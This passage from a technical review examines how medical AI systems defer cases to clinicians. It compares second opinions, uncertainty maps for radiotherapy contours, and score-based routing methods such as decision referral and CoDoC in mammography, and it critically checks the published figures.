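| Nobody | 6.3% | 41.6% | 47.9% |
| Cases where the first pathologist wanted one | 4.3% | 41.2% | 45.5% |
| Everybody | 3.1% | 41.7% | 44.8% |

Second opinions for every patient halved the share of diagnoses that were too severe but did not change the much larger share that were too mild. Many pathologists made the same mistake, so adding more opinions did not correct it. The error rates are higher than in ordinary practice because the researchers deliberately included many severe cases.

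The second row is a useful benchmark for any disagreement model. The pathologists wanted a second opinion on 43.4% of their readings, and getting one for only those readings achieved 2.4 of the 3.1 points gained by getting one for every reading. To beat this benchmark, a model would have to choose cases better than the first doctor does by flagging the ones they doubt. The retinal study did not make this comparison.

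Choosing cases for a second opinion by the first diagnosis can do harm. When only samples that the first pathologist had put in the most severe category got a second opinion, the share of samples truly in that category that received too mild a final diagnosis rose from 27.9% to 33.6%. This happened because the second opinions could only confirm or lower the first diagnosis.

Pathologists' training can matter more than the number of pathologists who read a sample. General pathologists misclassified 66.2% of thin invasive melanomas on a single reading, compared with 43.5% for pathologists with specialist skin training. Getting a second opinion on every case, from a mix of the two groups, reduced the error rate on these melanomas only from 57.2% to 52.4%.

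Second opinions helped more in a narrower task, scoring breast cancer stains. In *External quality assessment (EQA) program for the immunohistochemical detection*, agreement with the reference scores rose from 80.9% with single readings to 90.9% with second opinions.

When an image is ambiguous, a second opinion may be only another guess. If doctors split 50/50, a third reading breaks the tie but is no more likely to be right than either of the first two. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same breast biopsy twice repeated their own diagnosis of atypia (abnormal but not cancerous cells) only 53% of the time.

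Getting more information may help more than consulting another doctor. In the health questions that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was unclear, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was real medical ambiguity and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. These physicians were judging an AI's answers, so the pattern may not hold for diagnosis.

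## Uncertainty maps for checking automated contours

Doctors disagree about both what a tumour is and where it ends. Disagreement about the boundary matters in radiotherapy, because planners aim the radiation at an outline of the tumour and try to spare the organs around it. An AI can draw these outlines, a task called segmentation, by deciding whether each voxel (a small block of a 3D scan) belongs to the structure. A clinician then checks and corrects each outline, or contour.

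Checking contours is much faster than drawing them. *BAT-RM* (2026) tested AI contours for cervical cancer with doctors at three levels of experience. The groups averaged between 49 and 152 minutes per patient without the AI and between 12 and 29 minutes with it, and they left 31% to 70% of cases unedited. When most contours are good, the clinician's main job is to find the few mistakes. An uncertainty map could help by colouring the voxels where the AI's uncertainty is high. To skip some checks, a hospital would need a single score for each patient, so that it could defer the worst contours to a clinician.

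### How close two outlines are

The usual measure of contour quality is the Dice score, which is twice the number of voxels that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their sizes. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If an expert outlines 100 voxels, the AI outlines 80 and they share 72, the Dice score is 144/180 = 0.8.

The same boundary error lowers the Dice score more for small structures than for large ones. If the AI draws every outline 1 mm too wide all round, a spherical tumour with a radius of 10 mm gets a Dice score of 0.86, and one with a radius of 30 mm gets 0.95. Researchers therefore also report boundary distances. The mean surface distance is the average distance from each point on one outline to the nearest point on the other, calculated in both directions. It would be about 1 mm for both tumours. The 95% Hausdorff distance is the 95th percentile of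 these distances, so it is more sensitive to a large error on a small part of the outline.

### From a map to one score

Ensembles, dropout and test-time augmentation all produce several predictions for the same scan. Suppose five networks give a voxel tumour probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 0.56, which puts the voxel just inside the outline. The entropy of that average is 0.99 bits, close to the maximum. The uncertainty map shows this entropy for every voxel.

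To turn an uncertainty map into a deferral rule, engineers have to reduce it to one number. Averaging the uncertainty over the whole scan works badly. Voxels at the edge of a structure are nearly always uncertain, because even experts place the edge slightly differently. A large structure has more edge, so it has more uncertain voxels however well the AI has outlined it.

The invented cases below show the effect in a scan of 3 million voxels. Uncertain voxels have an entropy of 1 bit and the rest have zero. Each sampled outline includes a random half of the uncertain voxels.

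| Tumour | Voxels in outline | Uncertain voxels | Mean entropy, whole scan | Mean entropy, inside outline | Mean entropy, boundary left out | Dice between sampled outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, well outlined | 4,000 | 1,200, all at the boundary | 0.0004 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Large, well outlined | 113,000 | 11,300, all at the boundary | 0.0038 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Small, badly outlined | 4,000 | 2,700, of which 1,200 at the boundary | 0.0009 | 0.68 | 0.0005 | 0.75 |

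Averaging uncertainty over the whole scan gives the large, well-outlined tumour a score four times as high as that of the badly outlined one. A rule based on that score would refer the patient with the good outline to the clinician instead of the patient with the bad one.

Averaging only inside the outline puts the badly outlined tumour first, but it creates a milder bias the other way, because a small tumour has a larger share of its voxels at the edge. This bias may help when researchers judge the score against Dice, because Dice is lower for small tumours.

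Leaving out a band along the boundary removes the edge effect, but a lesion only a few voxels across may lie entirely within the band and so contribute nothing to the score. A related method divides the scan into small blocks and keeps only the score of the most uncertain block, so that the rest of a large scan doesn't mask a local problem.

The last column gives the average Dice score over all pairs of sampled outlines (ten pairs for five outlines), without using the voxel map. A low value means that the outlines disagree. This method needs several outlines of each scan, so it can't be used with a single prediction.

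### Throat tumours

In *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification and segmentation for oropharyngeal cancer use-case*, Sahlsten, Jaskari and colleagues (2024) tested several of these scores on cancers of the middle part of the throat. Experts find these tumours hard to outline, and their outlines agree with an average Dice score of only 0.61. The researchers trained two ensembles of five networks on combined PET and CT scans from 224 patients, and tested them on 67 patients from a separate cancer centre in Texas. One ensemble also used dropout and ran each network 60 times, giving 300 predictions per scan.

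The two ensembles drew almost equally good outlines. The average Dice score was 0.720 with dropout and 0.716 without, and the mean surface distance was about 2.3 mm for both. Sahlsten and colleagues counted an outline as poor if its Dice score was below 0.61, and used the training data to set a flagging threshold for each uncertainty score.

The table gives results for the dropout ensemble. The correlation is between certainty (the uncertainty score with its sign reversed) and Dice, so a useful score has a high positive correlation. The patient counts were calculated from the published percentages.

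| Uncertainty score | Correlation with Dice | Patients flagged | Poor outlines flagged, of 12 | Patients classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in tumour volume | 0.72 | 5 | 4 | 86.6% |
| Expected Dice | 0.70 | 6 | 4 | 85.1% |
| Total entropy, inside outline | 0.70 | 5 | 3 | 83.6% |
| Total entropy, whole scan | −0.26 | 32 | 5 | 49.3% |
| No flags at all | – | 0 | 0 | 82.1% |

The two entropy rows summarise the same kind of voxel map. Entropy averaged inside the outline was a good guide to quality. Entropy over the whole scan tended to be higher for the better outlines, and using it to flag 32 of the 67 patients caught no more poor outlines than choosing 32 at random would have. The choice of ensemble mattered far less than the region measured. Without dropout, the correlations were 0.68 inside the outline and −0.30 over the whole scan.

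The best score was the coefficient of variation of the volume, which is the standard deviation of the tumour's volume across the sampled outlines divided by its average. It takes very little computation but ignores position, so two outlines of equal volume on opposite sides of the throat would give a score of zero. "Expected Dice" compares the final outline with outlines drawn at random from the voxel probabilities. Sahlsten and colleagues left out the pairwise Dice score because of the amount of computation it requires, since 300 outlines make 44,850 pairs.

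A system that never flagged anyone would have been right for 82.1% of patients, because 55 of the 67 outlines were acceptable. The 86.6% that the paper presents as accurate prediction of outline quality is only 4.5 percentage points higher. The best score missed eight of the 12 poor outlines. With so few poor outlines, the share it catches is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 10% to 65%.

The thresholds were too lenient for the new centre. A volume-variation threshold that corresponded to a Dice score of 0.80 on the training data accepted all 67 patients, whose average Dice score was 0.72. The threshold for 0.85 accepted 47 patients, with an average of 0.77, and the threshold for 0.90 accepted only two. Ordinary use would probably be harder, because the researchers cropped every scan around the expert's outline, so the AI never had to find the tumour.

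### Kidneys, hearts and other structures

A score that works for throat tumours may fail elsewhere. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) compared methods on 3D scans of brain tumours, hearts, prostates, COVID-19 lung lesions and kidney tumours, and on a simplified set of 2D brain images. Most test sets included a shift, such as scanners or hospitals absent from the training data. The researchers ranked whole scans by each score and drew risk-coverage curves, with 1 minus Dice as the error.

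The average Dice between the outlines of a five-network ensemble was the best score overall, and the same calculation with dropout came a close second. On the kidney and COVID-19 scans, the ensemble's area under the curve was more than 0.1 lower than that of the usual baseline, a single network's entropy averaged over the scan. Averaged over all coverages, the contours that the system kept therefore had a mean Dice more than 0.1 higher with the ensemble. The baseline clearly beat random deferral only for hearts and prostates.

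Part of that gain came from the ensemble itself, which produced better outlines than a single network and usually more informative maps. But averaging the ensemble's entropy over the scan lost much of the benefit. Leaving out the boundary or using the most uncertain block helped only a little, and which did better varied between datasets. Small models trained to predict Dice from features of the map did well on most datasets but failed badly on prostates, where they had only 26 training scans.

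Zenk and colleagues also tested a Mahalanobis detector, which flags unfamiliar images. It was the best method on most datasets at recognising scans from a new source, but it was not among the best at finding bad contours, because the networks still outline many unfamiliar scans well. In some prostate scans, a coil in the rectum changed the image so much that the networks failed completely. Their outlines were also unstable in these scans, so the pairwise Dice score could often reveal the failure.

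### Deferring parts of an image

A system can also keep most of a contour and defer only the doubtful parts. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, studied this on photographs of the retina, where the AI marks which pixels belong to blood vessels. The main test used 20 photographs. Maganti made one uncertainty map from 30 dropout runs and another from six flipped or rotated copies, and combined each map with three deferral rules:

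- The global rule defers every pixel above a fixed uncertainty threshold.
- The adaptive rule defers the same share of pixels in every photograph, starting with the most uncertain.
- The confidence-aware rule multiplies each pixel's uncertainty by a number that is 1 when the vessel probability is 0.5 and falls to 0 as the probability approaches 0 or 1. If two pixels both have an uncertainty of 0.05, one with a probability of 0.52 scores 0.048 and one with 0.92 scores 0.008.

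The table shows how far each combination cut the error rate on the pixels that the AI kept.

| Deferral rule | Dropout: deferred | Dropout: error cut | Augmentation: deferred | Augmentation: error cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 33.4% | 26.5% | 13.2% | 55.1% |
| Adaptive | 25.0% | 42.4% | 25.0% | 79.5% |
| Confidence-aware | 10.9% | 48.8% | 12.1% | 55.1% |

Maganti concludes that most of the benefit depends on the deferral rule. The table supports this for dropout, where the confidence-aware rule cut errors by nearly twice as much as the global rule while deferring a third as many pixels. The results under the adaptive rule don't support it, because both maps deferred exactly 25% of pixels, yet the better map cut errors by nearly twice as much as the other. A good rule can apparently make up for a weak map, so neither can be judged alone. For whole scans, there is stronger evidence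 that aggregation matters more than the map, because aggregation reversed the relationship between uncertainty and quality in the throat study.

These figures are rough. Dropout's AUROC for finding wrong pixels is 0.722 in the main results but 0.838 in a later comparison with the same number of runs. Augmentation's is 0.881, so the gap between the maps could be large or fairly small.

The 79.5% cut also requires a lot of checking. The AI gets 64 of every 1,000 pixels wrong. The adaptive rule defers 250 of the 1,000, including about 54 that are wrong and 196 that are right, and misses about 10 errors. Vessels typically fill only 100 to 150 of the 1,000 pixels, so the clinician would have to review an area larger than all the vessels. No clinician took part in the study.

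On photographs from two other collections, the uncertainty scores identified errors nearly as well as before, although the outlines were worse. Mild noise and blur had a much larger effect, lowering the error reduction under the adaptive rule from 45.6% to 7.9%.

### Structures the AI misses with confidence

These scores all depend on the AI being at least somewhat uncertain where it is wrong. Maganti names thin retinal vessels as the most dangerous exception. The network can label an entire vessel as background with high confidence, so no uncertainty threshold would defer its pixels to a clinician.

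The opposite error, outlining too much, can also go undetected. In one kidney scan that Zenk and colleagues examined, the networks outlined masses outside the kidneys and a kidney that did not exist. Because they all outlined the same wrong region, the pairwise Dice score did not flag the error.

Dice can be high even when the AI misses an entire structure. Suppose a patient has a tumour of 4,000 voxels and a separate nodule of 500, and the AI outlines the tumour perfectly but misses the nodule. Dice is 8,000/8,500 = 0.94, a high score, although the treatment plan may give the nodule too little radiation. The 95% Hausdorff distance would reveal the error, because the nodule makes up about a fifth of the total surface in the expert's outline. In routine use, there is no expert outline to compare with. If every network misses the nodule, the map shows no uncertainty there and the sampled outlines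 agree.

If every network misses the only tumour in a scan, all their outlines are empty. The Dice score between two empty outlines is 0/0, and software that treats this as perfect agreement would give the patient the lowest possible uncertainty.

### What oncologists do with a map

There is very little evidence on whether uncertainty maps help clinicians correct contours. Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) describe their study, *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, as the first to measure the effect on oncologists' behaviour in a clinical setting. Four experienced oncologists in Sweden corrected AI contours of the prostate and rectum for 35 patients. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same original contours again, this time with a coloured map showing how much ten networks disagreed at each voxel.

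Three of the oncologists timed themselves, and all three were faster with the map. Their median times per patient fell by 0.7, 1 and 2 minutes, or 14% to 33%. The fourth estimated 7 minutes for both rounds.

The largest change was in the areas of low uncertainty, where the oncologists edited 50% fewer prostate voxels than before. Rogowski and colleagues had expected them to concentrate on the uncertain areas. For one patient, an oncologist's prostate contour had a Dice score of 0.91 with the AI's original in the first round and 0.98 in the second. Edits to the rectum showed no clear trend.

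Practice or fatigue may explain some of this, since the round with the map always came second and nobody repeated the task without the map. The rectum results are slight evidence against that explanation, because practice or fatigue should have reduced edits to the rectum contours too.

The study can't show whether the contours improved, because it had no independent reference contour. An edit that an oncologist no longer made could have been either needless or necessary. For the same reason, the study did not count errors missed in confident regions. The AI's contours were also already very good, with a median Dice score of 0.97 to 0.99 against the oncologists' first corrections, so there were few serious errors to miss.

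The oncologists' opinions of the map poorly reflected how much it influenced them. As a group, they were slightly less confident in their prostate contours with the map, even though they changed the contours less. The one oncologist who did not find the map helpful had the largest change in ratings.

Most other evidence from clinicians concerns what they would like to see. *Toward uncertainty-aware manual delineation of brain tumours using eye-tracking and image-derived features* reports a survey in which 18 medical professionals in Switzerland rated the usefulness of uncertainty marks on hand-drawn contours at a median of 8 out of 10. Rogowski and colleagues cite one study in which oncologists preferred a rainbow colour scale, and another in which oncologists and radiation therapists preferred a map that marks each voxel only as certain or uncertain. Their own participants raised the more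 serious concern that inexperienced oncologists might hesitate to edit outside the coloured areas, which is where a structure that the AI had confidently missed would lie.

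## Routing cases by the score of a finished model

A hospital that buys a diagnostic AI usually can't retrain it. Regulators approve the model in a fixed form, and the manufacturer seldom shares its code or training data. The hospital gets a score for each image and must base its deferral rule on that score. Decision referral sets two thresholds on the score. CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow) also uses clinicians' past readings to find the scores at which they do better than the AI.

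### Decision referral

Leibig and colleagues developed decision referral on 1,193,197 mammography exams from 453,104 women at eight German screening sites. They trained the network and set its thresholds at six sites and kept the other two for the external test. In their main example, 3% of the cancers in the validation data scored below the lower threshold, and 2% of the normal exams scored above the upper one.

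They measured the combined accuracy by retrospective simulation, which replays stored cases under a new rule. For each exam, they used the AI's answer if the score fell outside the thresholds and the radiologist's recorded decision if it fell between them. The table shows the external results for three of the threshold pairs they tried.

| Who decides | Cancers below lower threshold (validation data) | Normal exams above upper threshold (validation data) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams the AI correctly clears |
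|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | – | – | 87.2% | 93.4% | 0 |
| AI alone | – | – | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| AI and radiologist | 5% | 1% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| AI and radiologist | 3% | 2% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| AI and radiologist | 1% | 5% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

If 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, the setup in the main example (fourth row) would find one or two more of those cancers than a single radiologist would and raise about 90 fewer false alarms. The AI would clear about 6,300 of the women.

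The combination beat both the AI and the radiologist because the AI was very accurate at the two ends of its scale. Its AUROC for detecting cancer was 0.982 on the exams it decided, compared with 0.951 on all exams. Removing exams with middling scores raises almost any classifier's AUROC, so it matters more that the radiologists were less accurate than the AI on the exams the AI decided.

However, this gain is relative to one radiologist rather than the usual pair. The data included only cancers that at least one of the two radiologists had found, so the AI could only recover cancers that one had missed and the other had caught. At 89.8% sensitivity, the combination missed about a tenth of the cancers the two radiologists found together.

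The simulation also differs from the product that Leibig and colleagues describe, because it assumes that radiologists never overrule the AI's normal reports or warnings. Vara, the company that funded the study and employed several of the researchers, would give radiologists a prefilled normal report for each exam the AI clears, and would warn them if they saw little cause for concern in an exam that the AI scored above the upper threshold. Radiologists could overrule either one.

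### Too few cancers to fix the thresholds

Leibig and colleagues chose their two thresholds by threshold search, which tries many pairs on stored cases and keeps the pair with the best results. They had many cancers to use in the search, because their validation set came from as large a share of the women as their internal test set, which contained 1,670 cancers. A single hospital may have only a few dozen cancers to use in such a search.

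Deferring a case changes the answer only if the AI and the clinician disagree, so only those cases can affect the choice. Suppose a small hospital has five such cases, and the AI recalls women with scores above 0.5.

| AI score | True diagnosis | AI's answer | Clinician's answer | Better to defer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Healthy | Healthy | Cancer | No |
| 0.31 | Cancer | Healthy | Cancer | Yes |
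| 0.44 | Cancer | Healthy | Cancer | Yes |
| 0.62 | Healthy | Cancer | Healthy | Yes |
| 0.85 | Cancer | Cancer | Healthy | No |

Any deferral band that starts between 0.12 and 0.31 and ends between 0.62 and 0.85 gets all five cases right. A band from 0.13 to 0.84 therefore ties with one from 0.30 to 0.63. If 2,000 of the hospital's next 10,000 women score between 0.13 and 0.30, the wider band sends 2,000 more exams to clinicians. The hospital could break the tie by choosing the narrowest band, but then if a woman with cancer scores 0.29 next year, the AI will clear her and no clinician will see her mammogram.

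In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) call this problem underspecification. They designed CoDoC to solve it.

### How CoDoC chooses the deferral band

CoDoC learns its deferral rule in five steps:

1. Collect tuning cases that the AI did not train on. For each one, record the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or laboratory test.
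2. Sort the cases into four groups: ill patients whom the clinician called ill, ill patients whom the clinician called healthy, and the same two groups for healthy patients.
3. Turn the scores in each group into a smooth curve. The method replaces each case with a small bump centred on its score and adds up the bumps. Engineers choose the width of the bumps using a separate set of cases.
4. At every score, use the four curves to calculate the advantage of asking the clinician.
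5. Defer wherever the advantage is positive.

The advantage depends on a weight, λ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity. Suppose the aim is to maximise λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity. Where the AI's answer is "healthy", asking the clinician helps the ill patients whom the clinician would recognise and harms the healthy ones whom the clinician would wrongly call ill:

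advantage = λ × (share of all ill patients helped) − (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy patients harmed)

When the AI answers "ill", the roles of the two groups are reversed, because the clinician can help healthy patients by clearing them and harm ill patients by missing their disease. The invented figures below use λ = 0.5.

| AI score | AI's answer | Patients helped by the clinician | Patients harmed by the clinician | Advantage (points) | Who decides |
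|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | Healthy | 1% of the ill | 3% of the healthy | −1.0 | AI |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Healthy | 12% of the ill | 2% of the healthy | +5.0 | Clinician |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Ill | 4% of the healthy | 2% of the ill | +1.0 | Clinician |
| 0.8 to 1 | Ill | 0.5% of the healthy | 6% of the ill | −2.75 | AI |

This calculation uses the clinician's past performance on cases with each score, whereas Chow's rule assigns every deferral the same loss. The calculation leaves out the clinician's time unless the hospital adds a penalty for deferral.

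The weight λ is easy to misread because it applies to rates rather than individual cases. With λ = 0.5, one percentage point of sensitivity is worth one point of specificity, but far more of the women screened are healthy than ill. If 6 in 1,000 have cancer, this weight treats one missed cancer as being as serious as 166 false alarms. To make a missed cancer 20 times as serious as a false alarm, as in the earlier examples, λ would have to be about 0.11.

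Smoothing also breaks the tie in the five-case example. With narrow bumps of equal size, the advantage changes sign halfway between neighbouring cases, so the band runs from about 0.215 to 0.735. This is a reasonable compromise, but five cases are too few to show that 0.215 is a better limit than 0.15.

Smoothing mattered only when data were scarce. Dvijotham and colleagues found that threshold search and CoDoC gave nearly identical results with large tuning sets, but CoDoC did better on mammograms from NYU Langone Health, where the tuning data included only 26 cancers.

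### CoDoC in breast screening

The main test used mammograms from two screening centres in England. Dvijotham and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, tuned CoDoC on 60,755 cases, including 1,198 cancers. They fitted the curves on 12,169 of these cases (243 cancers) and used the rest to choose between versions. The test set had 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. This standard is stricter than the German one because it includes cancers that both readers missed, so the sensitivities are much lower.

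CoDoC could defer either to the first reader or to the full British procedure, in which two readers interpret each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
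| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with first reader, tuned for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with first reader, tuned for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |

The best-known result is in the fourth row. The preprint's abstract reports 25% fewer false positives than double reading, with as many cancers detected, and a 66% cut in clinicians' workload. Google DeepMind (2023) repeated the 25% figure when it announced the published version. However, the specificities in the preprint imply that false positives fell by only about 20%, from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer, and rounding can't account for the difference. Recalls fell by even less, from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, because they also include women with cancer.

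The workload figure is more reliable. Human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, so the AI decided roughly two-thirds of the exams alone.

When tuned for sensitivity, CoDoC found about 14 more of the 414 cancers than double reading did, but raised about 250 more false alarms, or 18 for each extra cancer. Dvijotham and colleagues describe the specificity as non-inferior, but their test allowed it to fall by up to five percentage points. With the same margin for sensitivity, a system could miss 20 more of the 414 cancers and still pass.

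That margin also weakens their claim that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than double reading while using only 15% of one reader's workload. The version with that workload had a sensitivity of 64.4%, compared with 67.6% for double reading. It would have missed about 13 more cancers and raised about 100 fewer false alarms.

CoDoC adapted to some of the AI's weaknesses without any information about the patients. Among women over 70, the AI had much lower specificity than the human reader. CoDoC deferred more of these women's cases to the reader, which recovered much of the lost specificity, although the reader alone still had higher specificity.

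The American results cover more varied conditions but include fewer cancers. At NYU, a different developer's AI had a specificity of 70.0%, radiologists reached 84.5%, and CoDoC reached 90.9% with 53% fewer human readings. CoDoC and the radiologists both had a sensitivity of 96.7%, which corresponds to 29 of the roughly 30 cancers in the test set, so one more missed cancer would have lowered either figure by more than three points.

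Dvijotham and colleagues also tested Google's AI at an American community screening centre that had not supplied its training data, and its accuracy dropped. After they tuned CoDoC on 8,783 local cases (139 cancers), CoDoC's specificity was 3.2 points higher than the radiologists', and it needed 55% fewer readings. This is encouraging for hospitals that can't retrain a model but have stored readings for more than a hundred cancers.

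### Two tuberculosis systems that deferral could not improve

Chest X-rays can show which patients need a laboratory test for tuberculosis. Dvijotham and colleagues used X-rays from 23,954 people at three centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, half for tuning and half for testing. Five commercial AI systems had scored every X-ray, radiologists had read each one independently, and everyone had taken the laboratory test. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%.

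| AI system | AI alone: sensitivity, specificity | CoDoC: sensitivity, specificity | Fall in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9%, 65.6% | 90.5%, 68.3% | 8% |
| 2 | 89.5%, 62.5% | 89.3%, 64.2% | 5% |
| 3 | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% | 13% |
| 4 | 91.9%, 67.9% | 90.6%, 70.8% | 9% |
| 5 | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% | 8% |

The abstract reports 5% to 15% fewer false positives for three of the five systems, and the figures in the table are roughly consistent with this. The AI alone needs no radiologist, but CoDoC required one to read about one X-ray in three or four, depending on the system, to achieve this reduction.

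Systems 4 and 5 also seem to improve, but they lost at least a point of sensitivity. A hospital can make that trade with the AI alone by raising the threshold, so Dvijotham and colleagues did not count it as a gain.

The researchers then tested whether any rule based only on the score could have helped systems 4 and 5. They allowed up to ten separate deferral bands instead of a simple rule and deliberately fitted the bands to the test cases, so no score-based rule chosen without seeing those cases should do better. The result for both systems was still very close to that of the AI alone.

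A rule that routes cases by a finished model's score has to treat all patients with the same score alike. Suppose 100 patients share a score, and a radiologist would correct six of the AI's errors among them but make nine new ones. Deferring all 100 would result in a net increase of three errors. Deferring only the six patients whose errors the radiologist would correct would remove six errors, but the score can't distinguish them from the other 94.

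A hospital could run this check on its own stored cases before it buys or builds a deferral system. If even the overfitted rule shows no gain, there is no point in tuning a real one. A gain is weaker evidence, because part of it will come from the overfitting.

### What stored readings leave out

All these figures reuse readings that clinicians made without the deferral system, so they can't show how accurate clinicians would be with it.

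One difficulty is that deferral changes the mix of cases radiologists read. In the main German example, if they read every exam the AI did not clear, they would read about 3,700 of 10,000 exams, including 58 of the 60 cancers. Cancers would make up 1.6% of their cases instead of 0.6%. Radiologists who find cancer more than twice as often may become more alert or quicker to recall patients, and researchers can't tell which from stored readings.

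Also, nobody acted on the AI's recalls. If the AI scored a mammogram as suspicious and cancer appeared two years later, that counts as a correct detection in the English data, but further tests at the time might have found nothing. The estimate of 14 extra cancers is therefore probably optimistic.

The results also depend on which reader's stored decisions a simulation uses. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* simulated replacing either the first or the second reader with an AI. Both versions roughly halved the number of readings, but the second readers in that programme were more experienced and more accurate, so replacing them was expected to lower the number of cancers found. A study that kept only the better reader's decisions would make the same AI look more useful.

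Some simulations try to include clinicians' reactions to the AI. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* (2024) used Australian data to model five ways of adding an AI and the possible effects of automation bias. Such simulations show how much the results depend on clinicians' behaviour, but researchers still have to make assumptions about that behaviour.

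The problem extends beyond deferral. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review from 2026, included 21 studies. Eighteen were retrospective, one was a randomised trial, and none measured patient outcomes. German centres have since used AI in live screening, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes.

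### Later tests of score-based routing

In the closest follow-up, Verboom and colleagues tested what they call hybrid reading on 41,469 exams from 15,522 women in Utrecht, the Netherlands, with 332 screen-detected cancers and 34 interval cancers. If the AI's uncertainty was low, it decided whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam. According to The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading*, they used part of the data to set the thresholds. The best uncertainty score was the entropy of the AI's average probability of cancer for the most suspicious region.

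*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that radiologists had to read 61.9% of the exams, and that both recalls and detected cancers stayed close to the levels of double reading. Healthcare in Europe shows the only screen-detected cancer that the AI would have missed, in a 52-year-old woman. The 38% reduction in reading is much smaller than in the German and English simulations, possibly because entropy is symmetrical. If the AI has a single yes-or-no probability, a limit of 0.19 bits lets it decide only below 3% or above 97%, whereas decision referral can set the two limits separately.

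Verboom said in RSNA's *AI Improves Mammogram Interpretation* that further research, ideally a prospective trial, should measure how much reading time this approach would save. The deferred exams are probably harder than average, so reading 38% fewer exams may save less than 38% of the time.

A larger British-style comparison, *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, used 306,839 past mammograms to simulate two other ways of dividing the reading between AI and radiologists. Workload fell by 42.5% and 39.6%, and recalls fell from 4.4% to 4.1% of women. Both methods found about 0.1 fewer cancers per 1,000 women. This difference passed the non-inferiority test, but it amounts to about 35 women in a dataset of this size.

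In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) extended CoDoC's advantage calculation to the five stages of liver scarring. They turned the stages into four yes-or-no questions, such as whether scarring had reached stage 2 or above. The table uses the Obuchowski index, a version of AUROC for ordered stages.

| Test set | Radiologists | AI alone | AI with deferral | Patients deferred |
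|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 36 of 192 |
| Lanzhou | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 26 of 99 |
| Chengdu | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 4 of 50 |

Accuracy barely changed, and the test sets are too small to confirm differences of 0.01 or 0.02. More usefully, the combined system matched the radiologists while deferring between 8% and 26% of patients. Many of the deferred patients also seemed to be the right ones to defer. At the first hospital, deferral made the diagnosis match the tissue sample, or come closer to it, for 23 of the 36 deferred patients.

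Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) report the least favourable result in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*. They kept the AI fixed and trained a separate router to choose between it and a radiologist. The router could use the AI's output, the name of the finding and features of the image. The main dataset had 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read both with and without AI help. Different radiologists had read different X-rays, so Sun and colleagues pooled their answers into one average reader. The AI was right 92.0% of the time, and unaided radiologists 91.9%. The best router scored 92.0%, no better than letting the AI decide every case.

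When Sun and colleagues added a third option, a radiologist who sees the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5% with 38% of cases deferred. That increase is hard to explain. Radiologists with AI help were right only 92.3% of the time, and the router did equally well when its only input was the name of the finding. Such a router can only pick the best reader for each finding. Sun and colleagues also indicate that aided radiologists' accuracy fell between that of the AI and that of unaided radiologists on most findings. If so, choosing between the AI and an unaided radiologist should already have produced most of the gain, but it produced none. The 97.5% figure needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

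## Training a model to decide when to defer

Developers who can still train the AI can instead use learning to defer, which adds a "defer" output to the model's possible diagnoses and trains it on clinicians' past answers as well as the true diagnoses. CoDoC uses only a finished model's score, but a model trained this way can use the whole image to decide whether to defer to a clinician. It can also specialise in the cases that clinicians get wrong.

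Madras and colleagues introduced the idea by replacing the fixed penalty for deferral in Chow's rule with the loss from the clinician's own answer. They tested this on health insurance records with a simulated doctor, a second network that had extra information about each patient's main condition. They reversed 30% of the simulated doctor's answers for men. The trained system then deferred women's cases more often than men's, an adjustment to the doctor's errors that a rule based only on the AI's score could not have made.

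### A loss that depends on the clinician's answer

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) adapted the original approach to classify everyday photographs into ten classes and found that the system never deferred. The network's loss on its training images fell towards zero while the simulated expert's loss stayed the same, so deferring never reduced the total loss.

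Their replacement treats "defer" as one more class. The softmax gives a share to each diagnosis and to "defer", and the loss for each training case is:

loss = −log(share for the true diagnosis) − C × log(share for "defer")

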